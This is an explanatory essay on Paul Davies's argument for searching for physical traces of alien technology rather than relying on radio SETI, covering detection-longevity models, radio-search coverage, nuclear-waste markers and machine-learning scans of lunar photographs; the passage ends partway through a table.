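# Paul Davies's "Footprints of alien technology" and the case against relying on radio signals in SETI

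## What Davies proposed and why he doubted radio searches

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, is the scientific effort to find evidence of technology that did not come from humans. SETI observations began in April 1960, when the American astronomer Frank Drake pointed a 26-metre radio dish at Green Bank, West Virginia, at two nearby stars. Since then, SETI has mostly meant listening for artificial radio signals. The physicist Paul Davies, of Arizona State University, was involved in SETI for three decades and chaired the international task group that plans for a detection. But he came to think that its main method rested on weak assumptions, and around 2010 he urged scientists to look for other traces of alien technology, on Earth as well as in space.

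A technosignature is any observable evidence of past or present technology, whether a signal, an object or a change to an environment. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) credit the astronomer Jill Tarter with coining the word in 2007 to group scattered kinds of search under one name. An artefact search is a search for objects or material left by alien technology, usually in the Solar System. In *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature*, Wright, Sheikh and colleagues (2018) count artefact searches as part of SETI, though at NASA "SETI" has sometimes meant only radio work.

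Postbiological intelligence runs on systems built by the biological species it descends from. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian Steven Dick treats it as a product of cultural evolution and lists Davies among the few writers who had raised the idea by the 1990s.

The Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is that a civilization has had ample time to spread through the Galaxy, yet there is no sign that one has. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross it in a million years. Vidal and colleagues calculate that 4,500 such crossings would fit into Earth's 4.5-billion-year history.

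### The paper and the texts around it

Davies first presented his proposal to the International Astronautical Congress in *Footprints of alien technology* (2010). *Acta Astronautica* published a paper of the same name, with a nearly identical abstract, online in August 2011 and in print in April 2012. *Footprints of alien technology* (2012) starts from the premise that any alien civilization, living or extinct, will have affected its surroundings. Researchers had already considered Dyson spheres, shells of material around a star that capture most of its light. Davies suggested that a very advanced technology might leave subtler marks, that some might lie in the Solar System or on Earth, and that whatever made them probably did so very long ago. He then asked what biological, geological and physical traces could remain and how to search for them.

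Neither radio nor machine intelligence appears in that abstract. Davies made his case against relying on radio in his book *The Eerie Silence* (2010) and in an article of the same title in the magazine *Physics World*. His most confident statement about machine intelligence and the rule about which searches deserve effort both come from *Searching for alien artifacts on the moon* (Davies and Wagner, 2013). He wrote that paper with Robert Wagner, then an undergraduate who worked on images from a lunar orbiter.

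### Why a radio message is unlikely

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the hope that a generous civilization might be beaming wisdom at Earth. In the magazine article *The eerie silence*, Davies (2010) objects that the speed of light limits what a distant civilization could know about us. In 2010, astronomers on a planet 500 light years away would have seen Earth as it was in 1510. They might have made out farmland or the Great Wall of China, but they would have detected no radio signals. Earth's first broadcasts would take another 400 years to reach them, and a reply would take 500 years to come back.

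If Earth's radio signals became detectable around 1910, a reply from a civilization *d* light years away could arrive no earlier than 1910 + 2*d*. By 2010, a reply could have reached us only from within 50 light years, and by 2026 only from within 58.

This argument rules out replies, but it is less decisive against a civilization that transmits without knowing whether anyone can receive the signal. Davies thought it would be pointless for anyone to start signalling before they had positive evidence of radio on Earth, but life on Earth has been detectable for far longer than radio has. From some stars, Earth passes in front of the Sun, and Vidal and colleagues note that observers there might have detected its biosphere billions of years ago. Those observers could have decided to signal every planet where they found life. Whether anyone would keep that up for so long depends on alien motives,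 which Davies knows no more about than Sagan did.

Eavesdropping is the obvious fallback, but Davies wrote in 2010 that Earth's largest antennas could not pick up television transmitters at interstellar distances. For everyday leakage, that still roughly holds. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away today's or near-term instruments could detect a copy of today's Earth. They found that an hour's observation with the Square Kilometre Array, the best radio receiver in prospect, could detect the combined leakage of mobile-phone networks out to 4 light years, just short of the nearest star. Detection distance grows with the square root of transmitter power, so the leakage would have to be roughly 16,000 times stronger to be detectable at 500 light years.

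Directed beams can be detected from much farther away. The same calculation gives 65 light years for the transmitters that command spacecraft and 12,000 for planetary radar, the pulses that astronomers bounce off planets and asteroids. Sensitivity is therefore no longer the obstacle to detecting the strongest beams, but the receiver has to be in the beam while it is on. Davies remarks that a signal meant for another planet is very unlikely to cross Earth by chance unless the Galaxy is full of civilizations exchanging messages.

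Davies put more hope in beacons. A civilization might build a powerful transmitter that sweeps the plane of the Galaxy like a lighthouse, as a monument, a warning or a way to attract attention, and it could keep running long after its builders had gone. But the usual radio search is badly suited to finding one. Astronomers listen to each target star for about half an hour, across a billion or more narrow channels, and their software picks out continuous signals. When it finds one, they point the telescope away and back to see whether the signal fades and returns, then ask a distant observatory to confirm it.

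A brief ping fails all of those checks. If a beam crosses Earth for one minute once a year, a half-hour session has about one chance in 17,000 of overlapping with it, and even then the follow-up finds nothing. Davies expected astronomers to attribute such an event to a natural cause or leave it unexplained.

Something like this may already have happened. On 15 August 1977 the Big Ear telescope in Ohio recorded the "Wow!" signal, a strong narrow-band burst lasting 72 seconds, which nobody has detected since. Davies called that rather a long pulse, but Vidal and colleagues point out that 72 seconds was the length of the telescope's observing window, which suggests a source at a fixed point in the sky. Only one of the telescope's two beams detected it, which would fit either a sweeping beacon or a rare natural flare, and a single event isn't enough to tell which it was.

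Davies's remedy was a set of dedicated instruments pointed at the star-rich part of the Milky Way for years. He did not expect anyone to pay for it. An economic study of beacons by Benford and colleagues, also from 2010, reached much the same plan by considering the sender, for whom continuous broadcasting would be extremely expensive. Both plans would still use radio telescopes, so this part of the case criticizes how astronomers listen.

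The most general objection is that expecting aliens to use radio at all means modelling them on ourselves. Foust's review of *The Eerie Silence* quotes Davies on SETI's "inbuilt bias towards anthropocentrism". Davies pressed this point less hard in *Paul Davies*, an interview with Cooper (2009) for *Astronomy Now*. There he defended radio and light as good long-range carriers for anyone, however advanced, because both travel well through the Galaxy and the laws of physics are the same everywhere. People still use rope and wheels, he said. If he is right, the criticism applies less to radio as a medium than to the assumption that somebody is deliberately transmitting to us.

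### Very old technology, probably in the hands of machines

Davies had a further reason for looking beyond messages, based on the Galaxy's age. The Galaxy is about 13 billion years old and the Solar System about 4.5 billion, so Earth-like planets may have existed for billions of years before Earth did. Davies saw no reason to favour one date over another, so he assumed that technological civilizations emerged at a roughly even rate over that span. The phrase "very long time ago" in the 2012 abstract reflects this assumption. If aliens ever visited, and were equally likely to do so at any point in Earth's history, the chance that they came within the last 10,000 years is about two in a million. Davies thought it more realistic that the rate rises with time, which would make the likely date of a visit more recent, tens or hundreds of millions of years ago.

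Alien intelligence may likewise have lasted for millions of years or more, and Davies and Wagner conclude that it will "almost certainly be dominated by post-biological intelligent systems". According to the magazine article, one can already foresee engineered information systems and modified neural networks on Earth merging into something far more capable than a human mind, so biological intelligence looks like a passing phase. The conclusion depends mainly on how long each phase lasts. If a species spends 1,000 years between its first radio and its machine successors, and the successors last 10 million years, machines account for 99.99 per cent of the time since its first radio.

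The argument holds only if the succession normally happens and the successors endure. Earth is the only example, and the succession has not happened here. In the article, Davies called the conclusion likely. In the later paper he wrote "almost certainly", which seems too strong, because he added no new argument, only references to two popular books, one of them his own.

Much of what Davies concludes from the premise follows without it, though. Humans could not predict what a ten-million-year-old technology would be like, whoever ran it. That is enough to support his and Wagner's proposal that scientists, with no fixed idea of what to look for, should search for "artificiality" of any kind, deliberate or accidental. Machine minds may even weaken the case for such a search, since Davies imagined some so small and cold that nobody would ever spot them.

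He compared the task to that of a detective investigating a death that may or may not be murder. In practice, it means looking for something that is present but should be absent, or absent but should be present. This reintroduces assumptions, as Davies and Wagner admit, because software finds only the features that someone has programmed it to find. A quarry worn down over a million years is harder to specify than a right angle.

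### Choosing searches by cost

If nobody can say what alien technology looks like, plausibility is a poor guide to where to look. Davies and Wagner therefore proposed choosing databases mainly by how much they cost to search. The reasoning is an expected-value comparison. A search is worth doing when

*pV* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that it turns up a genuine trace, *V* is the value of the discovery and *C* is the cost. Say, purely for illustration, that a confirmed discovery is worth 10 billion dollars. A scan costing 10,000 dollars then breaks even at a probability of one in a million.

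Davies's favourite example was the genome. Laboratories sequence DNA anyway, so a program that looks for an implanted message costs next to nothing to run. He told Reisz (2010), in the interview *Shoestring theories*, that this was a "crackpot idea" and that a positive result would stagger him. He would still run the program, and he thought a message in genomes no more ridiculous than one in radio waves.

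One obvious objection, which has some force, is that this reasoning would justify any cheap search, however fanciful. The inequality contains *p*, but "cost rather than plausibility" omits it. That does no harm if *C* is practically zero, or if nobody has grounds for rating one database above another. But there are endless nearly free searches, such as looking for messages in the spacing of craters or the digits of physical constants. Each would pass the test alone, but together they would take up all the time anyone had. Somebody therefore has to rank them, and the sensible ranking is by *pV*/*C*, which takes plausibility into account.

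In *Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches*, Sheikh (2019) adopts cost from Davies and Wagner as one of nine criteria, and includes telescope time, computing time and lost opportunities in it. Fewer searches count as free under this definition. However, Sheikh shares some of Davies's instinct, and expects breadth to serve the field better than depth because so little is known in advance.

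False alarms cost money too. If a search produces *n* of them and each takes *K* to check, the condition becomes

*pV* > *C* + *nK*

If the same 10,000-dollar scan flags 1,000 oddities, and each needs 500 dollars of an expert's time, the total cost is 510,000 dollars and the break-even probability rises from one in a million to about one in 20,000. A search for anything strange makes *n* large almost by design. Radio compares well here because extremely narrow-band emission has no known natural source, whereas Sheikh notes that waste heat from alien industry looks much like ordinary dust. Artefacts in the Solar System would be fairly unambiguous once a spacecraft had examined them, but *K* would then include the cost of the spacecraft.

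Anomalies can easily mislead, as one of Davies's own examples shows. Physicists have never found magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, and Davies suggested, half playfully, that aliens might have harvested the local supply for energy. In *The Eerie Silence*, a mostly admiring review of Davies's book, Carrigan (2010) replied that cosmic inflation, the rapid early expansion that would have thinned the particles out, beats this explanation "hands down".

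Some false alarms are scientifically useful. A survey for waste heat also catalogues dusty stars and young planetary systems, and the physicist Freeman Dyson held that every search for aliens should be planned to yield something interesting even if it finds none. The cost rule is most convincing for data that already exist and whose oddities would interest the people who collected them. It is much less convincing for the beacon search. Davies considered a beacon the most likely kind of radio detection, but looking for one properly would occupy dedicated instruments for years.

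### Davies's own estimate of the odds

Davies did not want radio astronomers to stop. Hsu (2011), in *The Search for Alien 'Footprints'*, quotes him as saying that projects such as the genome search "complement radio SETI, not undermine it", and reports that he hoped to spread the work from a small group of radio astronomers to scientists in general. He told Cooper that a practical reason to continue with radio was that the equipment and the people were already in place.

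Davies also did not expect success. According to Reisz, his provisional judgement in 2010 was that "we are probably the only intelligent beings in the Universe", and he would not have been very surprised to learn that the Solar System held the only life of any kind. His claims about ancient machine minds therefore describe what alien intelligence would probably be like if there were any.

The pessimism comes largely from one term in the Drake equation, which Frank Drake wrote down to organize the unknowns:

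*N* = *R*\* × *f*p × *n*e × *f*l × *f*i × *f*c × *L*

*N* is the number of communicating civilizations in the Galaxy. *R*\* is the rate at which Sun-like stars form, *f*p is the fraction of those stars with planets, and *n*e is the average number of Earth-like planets in each system. The next three terms are the fraction of those planets where life appears, the fraction of planets with life where intelligence evolves, and the fraction of intelligent species that develop the technology to communicate. *L* is how long such a civilization lasts.

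Astronomers can measure the early terms of the Drake equation. Davies saw no basis for estimating *f*l, the fraction of planets on which life appears, because nobody has a credible theory of how life began. He told Cooper that it could be zero, one or anything in between. That uncertainty is no more reason to think we are alone than to think we are not, so his conclusion that we probably are alone is more of a hunch than a calculation.

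Davies named a discovery that would change his view of *f*l, and biologists could look for it on Earth. If life starts easily wherever conditions suit it, it should have started here more than once. Most organisms are microbes, and biologists have built their methods around the familiar kind, so they could have missed microbes with a different biochemistry. Davies called this possible hidden population a shadow biosphere. If biologists found one and showed that it had a separate origin, he would take *f*l to be high on Earth-like planets everywhere.

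## Models of detection and the defence of radio searches

Davies argued that any alien technology we find is likely to be very old, because civilizations have had billions of years to arise. Simple models of detection support this claim, but they support his case against radio less strongly.

In the Drake equation, all the terms before *L* multiply together to give the rate at which communicating civilizations appear. The same reasoning works for technosignatures of any kind if *L* stands for longevity, the time a technosignature stays detectable, which can differ greatly from the lifetime of its makers. If the rate has been steady, it equals *N*tot, the number of technosignatures the Galaxy has ever produced, divided by *T*G, the Galaxy's age. The number detectable now is then

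*N* = *N*tot × *L* / *T*G

If *T*G is about 10 billion years, a technosignature that lasts 1,000 years is present for one ten-millionth of that time, so the Galaxy must have produced 10 million of them for us to expect one to exist today. If each lasts 100 million years, 100 are enough.

### A simulation of what we could detect

Balbi and Ćirković (2021), in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, took this further with a simulation. They cite Davies's 2012 paper as an example of "interstellar archaeology", the search for what extinct civilizations left behind. Their model adds the travel time of light. A technosignature at distance *R* that began *t* years ago and lasted *τ* years is detectable today only if

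*t* − *τ* ≤ *R*/*c* ≤ *t*

where *c* is the speed of light. The right-hand inequality means that its first light has had time to reach us, and the left-hand one that its last light has not yet gone past. For example, suppose a transmitter 600 light years away started up 5,000 years ago and ran for 1,000 years. Its last signal passed Earth 3,400 years ago, and nobody here can now detect it.

Balbi and Ćirković placed a million random technosignatures within 1,000 light years of Earth. In one version, the starting dates were spread evenly over the Galaxy's history. In another, they clustered around 1.5 billion years ago, an estimate based on the ages of Earth-like planets and the time humans took to evolve. Durations of every order of magnitude up to a billion years were equally likely. Balbi and Ćirković then kept only the technosignatures that met the light-travel condition. Nearly all of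 these lasted a million years or more, and in the second version their median age was over 100 million years. Extending the region to the whole Galaxy made very little difference.

A hand calculation gives nearly the same answer. The chance of detecting a technosignature is proportional to its duration, which exactly offsets the lower frequency of long durations in the assumed distribution. The durations of detectable technosignatures are therefore spread evenly between zero and a billion years, and only about one in 1,000 lasts less than a million years.

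This also shows how much depends on the assumed durations. If the shortest technosignatures last a year, giving each order of magnitude equal probability means that a third last longer than a million years, which is generous to long-lived ones. Balbi and Ćirković tried one alternative, making every duration up to a billion years equally likely, but that is more generous still, since 99.9 per cent then last more than a million years. If technosignatures instead became 100 times rarer with each tenfold increase in duration, thousand-year ones would outnumber million-year ones by a million to one. Even after allowing for their brevity, we would be 1,000 times likelier to detect a thousand-year one than a million-year one. So the paper's claim that its conclusion holds "irrespective of the underlying distribution" is too strong. Balbi and Ćirković do concede that technosignatures lasting over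 a million years may not exist.

They sort technosignatures into three classes by duration and calculate how many must have appeared within 1,000 light years for us to expect one now.

| Class | Typical duration | Number needed at a steady rate | Number needed if starting dates cluster 1.5 billion years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1,000 years | 10 million | 6 million |
| Type B | 1 million years | 10,000 | 5,000 |
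| Type C | 1 billion years | 10 | 5 |

Ten million is roughly the number of star systems in that volume, so nearly every star would need to have produced a Type A technosignature. Balbi and Ćirković call this clearly unrealistic. The requirement looks less implausible over the whole Galaxy, where 10 million is about one technosignature for every 10,000 stars. The model doesn't show whether we could detect anything from that far away, because it counts a technosignature as either detectable or not and ignores signal strength.

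The classes apply to technosignatures, not to the civilizations that made them. The Voyager probes could become Type B or even Type C objects, although humanity has had spaceflight for less than a century. A very old technosignature is therefore not evidence of a very old civilization, let alone of the machine minds that Davies expected.

Balbi and Ćirković sketch an illustrative model in which the risk that a technosignature ends rises for 1,000 years, stays level until 10,000 and then falls. The risk might fall if a civilization passed from biological to artificial life or learned to build things that last. Half the technosignatures end within about 800 years, but more than 1 per cent last over a million years. About 30,000 technosignatures within 1,000 light years would then be enough for one to be detectable today. Because the falling risk is an assumption, the model can't be used to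 argue that such a transition happens.

### Older than us, but by how much?

Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, considered living intelligences instead and excluded anything left by extinct ones because nobody could communicate with its makers. They compared the problem to an old forest, where trees over 1,000 years old might be 1 per cent of all the trees that ever grow but 10 per cent of those standing on any given day.

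They assumed that lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, in which the risk of ending is the same every year, and that the chance of detecting an intelligence is proportional to its lifetime. We would also catch it at a random point in its life. For a given mean lifetime *m*, these assumptions make the chance that a detected intelligence is older than ours

*P* = *e*^(−*A*/*m*)

where *A* is the age of our own technology so far. If *A* is 100 years and *m* is 1,000, the chance is about 90 per cent. If *m* is also 100, it falls to 37 per cent.

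Nobody knows *m*, so Kipping and colleagues averaged over a range of values, weighted using only the fact that our technology has already lasted *A* years. The chance passes one half once the largest mean lifetime allowed reaches about 2.7 times *A* (close to the number *e*), regardless of how long our technology eventually lasts. If its age is counted from the first radio transmissions, the threshold is only about 270 years.

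That condition is easy to accept, but it supports only a weak conclusion, since a civilization that had used radio for 150 years would count as older than ours. Reaching Davies's millions of years requires mean lifetimes of millions of years, which is consistent with the model but not supported by it.

The result reverses if long-lived intelligences become so hard to detect that living longer lowers their total chance of being detected. Kipping and colleagues think this unlikely, because humanity's other traces are growing even as its radio leakage declines, and hiding them all would take a lot of resources. But if intelligence usually ends up as the tiny, cold machines that Davies imagined, any intelligence we detect may well be young.

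### Signals pass and objects can stay

The longevity formula gives no reason to prefer objects over radio signals. Balbi and Ćirković recommend searching for "persistent beacons" as well as interstellar probes and giant structures, and an automatic transmitter that ran for a million years would be a Type B technosignature whether or not its builders survived.

The difference appears when the transmitter stops. Its last waves pass Earth after *R*/*c* years, which is at most about 100,000 years for anywhere in the Galaxy. For an object already in the Solar System, *R* is practically zero, so the light-travel condition requires only that the object still exists. If a civilization 500 light years away transmitted for 10,000 years, some 50 million years ago, and also sent a probe here, its signals could have been received on Earth only during a 10,000-year period long before there were people,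 but the probe could still be here if it has survived.

Measuring technosignatures by longevity also makes intermittent beacons seem easier to detect than they are. A beacon that sweeps across Earth for a minute each year, for a million years, counts in the model as a million-year technosignature, but its beam would be on us for less than two years in total. Unlike a dead probe, it would also need power and repairs throughout.

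However, a probe has to be sent, and a searcher in the Solar System can find an alien object only if it came here or is large enough to see from a distance, whereas a single transmission can reach every star in its path. Objects survive better than signals, but that advantage has to be weighed against the chance that one ever arrived, which neither model estimates.

A sender with a lot of data might still prefer to send it as a physical package. Vidal and colleagues point out that a package carrying *B* bits at speed *v* over a distance *r* delivers data at an average rate of *Bv*/*r*. Doubling the distance halves this rate, whereas it cuts the strength of a radio signal to a quarter. The recipient also doesn't have to be listening when the package arrives. This is a reason to look for artefacts sent deliberately, not only those left by accident, though it assumes a sender willing to wait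 thousands of years for delivery.

### The case for radio

Defenders of radio searches start with the physical advantages of radio waves. Sheikh, Hort and colleagues (2026) note in *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* that radio waves travel at the speed of light, pass through interstellar dust and carry information using less energy than light or X-rays do. Humans have also used radio for a century, so searchers don't have to guess at unknown technology.

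A radio signal can also be unmistakably artificial if it is narrow enough. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, puts the minimum bandwidth of natural sources at about a millionth of the signal's frequency. By this standard, the "Wow!" signal was about ten times too broad to rule out a natural origin. Margot's search uses channels hundreds of times finer than this limit. A narrow enough signal could still come from human equipment, as did all of the roughly 100 million candidates the search has recorded.

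Radio searches can also be defended on cost, which was Davies's own criterion. NASA awarded 11 technosignature grants between 1994 and 2024, totalling about $4.2 million, while a large mission to look for signs of life costs around $10 billion. Margot estimates that radio searches can cover a million times the volume of space that all planned searches for biological signs can. This is a good argument for radio over such missions, but not over Davies's cheapest proposals, which use data that other scientists have already collected.

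The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what to listen for. Margot accepts that the chance of picking up accidental transmissions is small and that SETI is most likely to succeed if somebody has built beacons. Sheikh and colleagues try to work out when such a beacon would be on. A sender who sees Earth pass in front of the Sun and a receiver on Earth could both choose the middle of that crossing without prior contact. The team's survey therefore follows the point in the sky directly opposite the Sun, where such a sender would be. Three nights of pilot observations in 2023 detected no signal. Timing the search this way is a sensible answer to Davies's worry about brief pings, but it works only if the sender knows about Earth and has had the same idea.

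### How much of the sky has anyone searched?

The defence that bears most directly on Davies is that radio astronomers have searched far too little for the lack of a detection to mean much. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) make this argument in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, where they name *The Eerie Silence* among the works that treat the lack of a detection as a reason to change strategy.

To measure how much had been searched, they defined a "cosmic haystack" with eight dimensions: three of space, plus the signal's strength, frequency, bandwidth, repetition rate and polarization. A complete search would detect every transmitter at least as powerful as the radar of the former Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, out to about 33,000 light years. It would cover frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz and signals that repeat as rarely as once a year. The large searches they added up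 had covered 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of this space. If the haystack were Earth's oceans, the searched part would be about 8,000 litres, the volume of a small swimming pool.

In 2010, Jill Tarter and colleagues published an earlier estimate of about a drinking glass. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) explains that this was the middle of a range, from 0.07 millilitres if a transmitter lasts 100 years to 2,100 litres if it lasts 3 billion. If Davies is right that alien technology lasts for an extremely long time, past searches have covered more of the relevant search space than the drinking glass suggests.

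Later work has not made the fraction look much larger. *Inferring the rate of technosignatures from 60 yr of nondetection* (2023) still used the swimming-pool comparison. Sheikh and colleagues have planned a survey that would take about four years and add between 7 and 41 litres to the pool.

These figures depend heavily on how the search space is bounded. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that the haystack is weighted towards high frequencies and treats improbable regions the same as likely ones. The assumed repetition rate also matters. For a search that listens for five minutes, counting only signals that repeat at least every five minutes, instead of at least once a year, increases the fraction covered about 100,000-fold. That fraction is still minute, so the main conclusion holds, but "a swimming pool out of the ocean" does not measure how likely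 the searches were to succeed.

A limit on the number of transmitters is easier to interpret. Margot's search covered more than 70,000 stars and found no alien signal. At 95 per cent confidence, fewer than one star in 16,000 within 20,000 light years has a transmitter that is always on, broadcasts in the band searched and appears at least 2,000 times as powerful as Arecibo's radar. This limit is informative, but among 10 billion stars it would still allow some 600,000 such transmitters. If a transmitter's beam points at Earth only part of the time, the limit must also be divided by that fraction. For a beacon that sweeps past for one minute a year, the result is over 100 per cent, so the search places no limit on how common such beacons are.

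Wright and colleagues are right that silence proves little, but this answers only part of Davies's case. Most of his doubts concerned what senders would know and how astronomers listen, and those doubts would remain however much of the search space had been covered. The same reasoning also supports Davies, whose 2012 paper Wright and colleagues cite when they say that nobody has looked hard enough to know whether there are alien machines in the Solar System.

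### From Dysonian SETI to a broader field

Like Davies, Robert Bradbury, Milan Ćirković and George Dvorsky wanted a wider search, and in 2011 they argued for "Dysonian SETI", named after Freeman Dyson. Vidal and colleagues use the term for searches for artefacts, megastructures and other large engineering works, which can succeed even if nobody is trying to communicate. Ćirković later co-wrote the longevity simulation, so it develops that programme rather than testing it independently.

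Radio astronomers took up the idea too. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute argued for artefact searches in 2020 and co-authored the 2026 survey with Sheikh.

In *The Case for Technosignatures*, addressed to scientists who look for biological signs of life, Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022) argued more broadly that technology need not be rarer than life, because it can spread to lifeless worlds and outlast its makers. The Drake equation suggests otherwise, since technology arises on only some living planets and perhaps lasts only briefly. In our Solar System, only Earth has an obvious biosphere, but spacecraft have also operated at Venus, Mars and Jupiter. Solar collectors on an airless moon might remain detectable for hundreds of millions of years.

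All this supports Davies's premise that traces can outlive civilizations. The paper claims only that technosignatures could be the more abundant kind of evidence. Its best example of an unambiguous technosignature is a narrow radio signal.

The 2026 review by Vidal and colleagues arranges possible technosignatures by distance, beginning with Earth, where it cites Davies's 2012 paper. Radio and other signals fill one long chapter among several. Vidal and colleagues regard radio SETI's assumptions about alien behaviour as a serious weakness, but they still rate light and radio as a "premium choice" for carrying information. They conclude that the science of technosignatures "need not be defined by communication alone".

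Davies's broader agenda has therefore become respectable, but it has not won priority. The review doesn't rank its proposals, and its authors say they would disagree with each other about the merits. They group Davies's genome searches with wormholes and unidentified aerial phenomena as ideas that are highly controversial, immature or poorly supported by observation.

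## Searches for physical traces on the Moon, in rocks and in genomes

Objects can outlast their makers, but any that aliens left in the Solar System have probably had to last a very long time. If a single visit was equally likely at any moment in the Solar System's 4.5 billion years, the chance that it fell within the last *t* years is

*P* = *t* / (4.5 billion years)

If an alien visit was equally likely at any time in the past 4.5 billion years, there is about a 2 per cent chance that it happened in the last 100 million years and an even chance that it happened more than 2.25 billion years ago. Davies and Wagner thought that even fairly large traces might be exceedingly hard to identify after 2 billion years, and that the best hope was a visit within the last few million years. The chance that it happened in the last 5 million years is only about one in 900.

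Davies preferred a rate that rises with time, but a gentle rise improves these odds only a little. If the rate had grown in proportion to the Solar System's age, the median date would still be 1.3 billion years ago. The rate would have to grow roughly as the ninth power of that age to bring the median to 300 million years ago, which is within the range Davies suggested. Repeated visits would help more. With 44 visits at random times, the latest would on average have come 100 million years ago.

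Weather, glaciers and the movement of the crust wear down whatever lies on Earth's surface, so ancient traces are unlikely to last there. Davies suggested that the scars of large mines might survive beneath later layers of rock, where a careful geological survey could find them. He did not describe any survey done for this purpose.

### Nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel is one of the more concrete things to look for. Every isotope of plutonium decays quickly compared with the age of the Solar System, so almost none of the plutonium present when the planets formed remains. Davies and Wagner argue that a plutonium deposit on the Moon would point to technology. Its composition might also show how old the fuel is and when somebody discarded it.

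Plutonium's rapid decay makes it a good marker but also destroys it. After a time *t*, the fraction left of an isotope with half-life *h* is 2^(−*t*/*h*).

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 100 million years | Left after 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-239 | 24,100 years | nothing | nothing |
| Plutonium-244 | about 81 million years | 42% | 0.02% |
| Uranium-235 | 704 million years | 91% | 37% |

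Plutonium-239 is the main isotope of plutonium that ordinary reactors make. After 100 million years, the formula gives a remaining fraction of about 10⁻¹²⁴⁹, so no atoms would be left. A tonne would decay to its last atom in about 2.2 million years, and the chance that a single randomly timed visit was that recent is about one in 2,000. Plutonium-244 lasts much longer, but ordinary reactors produce almost none. A search for plutonium would therefore detect only very recent visitors, or visitors who used an isotope that human engineers don't.

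An older nuclear waste dump might still be detectable from its uranium. Plutonium-239 decays into uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72 per cent of natural uranium today, so a deposit with a much higher proportion would be very unusual, even after a billion years.

Unusual uranium can have a natural cause, though. At Oklo in Gabon, a body of uranium ore sustained a nuclear chain reaction about 2 billion years ago. Uranium-235 then made up nearly 4 per cent of natural uranium, about the level in modern reactor fuel, and groundwater slowed the neutrons enough to keep the reaction going. French analysts discovered the ancient reaction in 1972 because the ore contained slightly too little uranium-235. Davies and Wagner mention Oklo when they argue that nuclear traces can last, but missing uranium-235 is also the kind of anomaly Davies wanted scientists to look for, so a natural reactor could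 be mistaken for alien technology. The Moon has no groundwater, so this natural explanation would be harder to apply there.

Even plutonium can form naturally, in violent events such as neutron star mergers. Physicists have detected minute amounts of plutonium-244 in material from the deep-sea floor, where it arrived with interstellar dust. But those atoms are spread extremely thinly, and a concentrated lump would still be very hard to explain without technology.

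Nobody has yet tested the idea on the Moon in the way Davies and Wagner described. They expected that an orbiter with a suitable gamma-ray detector could find unshielded waste near the surface. They thought the camera they were studying would be little help, because a dump would probably be small and inconspicuous.

### Photographs of the Moon

NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed the Moon since 2009 at resolutions down to half a metre per pixel. The Moon is close and has no weather to erode objects on its surface. Davies and Wagner cite calculations that an object a few tens of metres across could take hundreds of millions of years to disappear under dust and debris from impacts. Later impacts can also bring buried objects back to the surface.

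Davies and Wagner divided possible remains into messages, scientific instruments, trash, and the marks of mining or construction. Photographs would reveal some of these much more easily than others. Aliens who wanted a message to last a few million years might put it near an obvious landmark, such as the crater Tycho, with a beacon. A message meant to last hundreds of millions of years would have to be deep underground, out of reach of meteorites, so photographs wouldn't show it. Davies and Wagner suggested looking in places that anyone could single out, such as the poles or the point directly below Earth, but this would take ground-penetrating radar or digging.

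Instruments would be harder to find than messages, because their owners would have no reason to make them conspicuous and dust would coat them within a few hundred years. Dropped tools would probably be impossible to find, although a habitat dome might stay visible for millions of years. Lava tubes would protect trash almost indefinitely, but only a lander could look inside. A round open-cast mine might end up looking like a crater. The traces most likely to survive from a typical visit are therefore often invisible to a camera in orbit.

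Davies and Wagner reported one negative result. Some ground near the lunar poles is in almost constant sunlight, which makes it the obvious site for solar panels. The orbiter had photographed the poles well, and no obvious solar arrays had turned up. They didn't say how thoroughly anyone had looked, so this is weak evidence even against solar arrays.

The rest of the Moon was hard to search because there were so many pictures. The orbiter's team had released more than 340,000 frames, and a person needed 30 to 60 minutes to check one closely enough to find something like a small lander. Checking them all would take one person between 85 and 170 years of full-time work. Wagner had written software that screened about 200 frames an hour and could finish the collection in ten weeks, but it searched only for pits, and a person still had to judge the results.

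People had already found many artefacts in these pictures, all of them human, and they had known roughly where to look. Even with that knowledge, finding the crash site of India's Chandrayaan-2 lander in 2019 took about two months, according to Lesnikowski, Bickel and Angerhausen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Anomalous Features in Ultra-Large Planetary Remote Sensing Datasets*.

### Testing software on known spacecraft

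Lesnikowski and colleagues developed a method for finding unusual features on the Moon without specifying in advance what they look like. They cut lunar photographs into patches 64 pixels wide, about 32 metres on the ground at the best resolution, and trained a neural network on 52 million of them. The network compresses each patch into a short numerical code, then rebuilds the picture from that code. It rebuilds unusual features much less accurately than ordinary lunar ground, so a large difference between the original and the copy produces a high anomaly score.

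Davies and Wagner's paper helped inspire the follow-up, *A Machine Learning Based Search for Lunar Anomalies*, by Kelahan, Angerhausen and colleagues (2026), who tested the network on 13 landing and crash sites, including all six Apollo landers and China's Chang'e 6. Its average precision was 3.02 times that of random selection. Precision is the share of flagged patches that contain the target, and average precision combines this share over all possible score cut-offs.

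Natural features scored higher than spacecraft. Kelahan and colleagues attribute this partly to size, because things that fill a patch tend to score higher. They also ran the network on two sites in the craters Plaskett and Paracelsus C that enthusiasts had picked out as strange. Both scored high, but one is an outcrop of bedrock and the other includes two angular boulders. A high score indicates that a feature is unusual, and unusual features on the Moon are nearly always rocks.

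A threefold gain over random selection is also small in absolute terms, because random selection almost never succeeds. The earlier results from Lesnikowski and colleagues show the approximate scale. The last column is a rough estimate based on the other three.

| Target | Patches showing it | Patches searched | Gain over random selection | Patches to check for each hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyor 3 | 39 | 2.5 million | 2.2 times | 29,000 |
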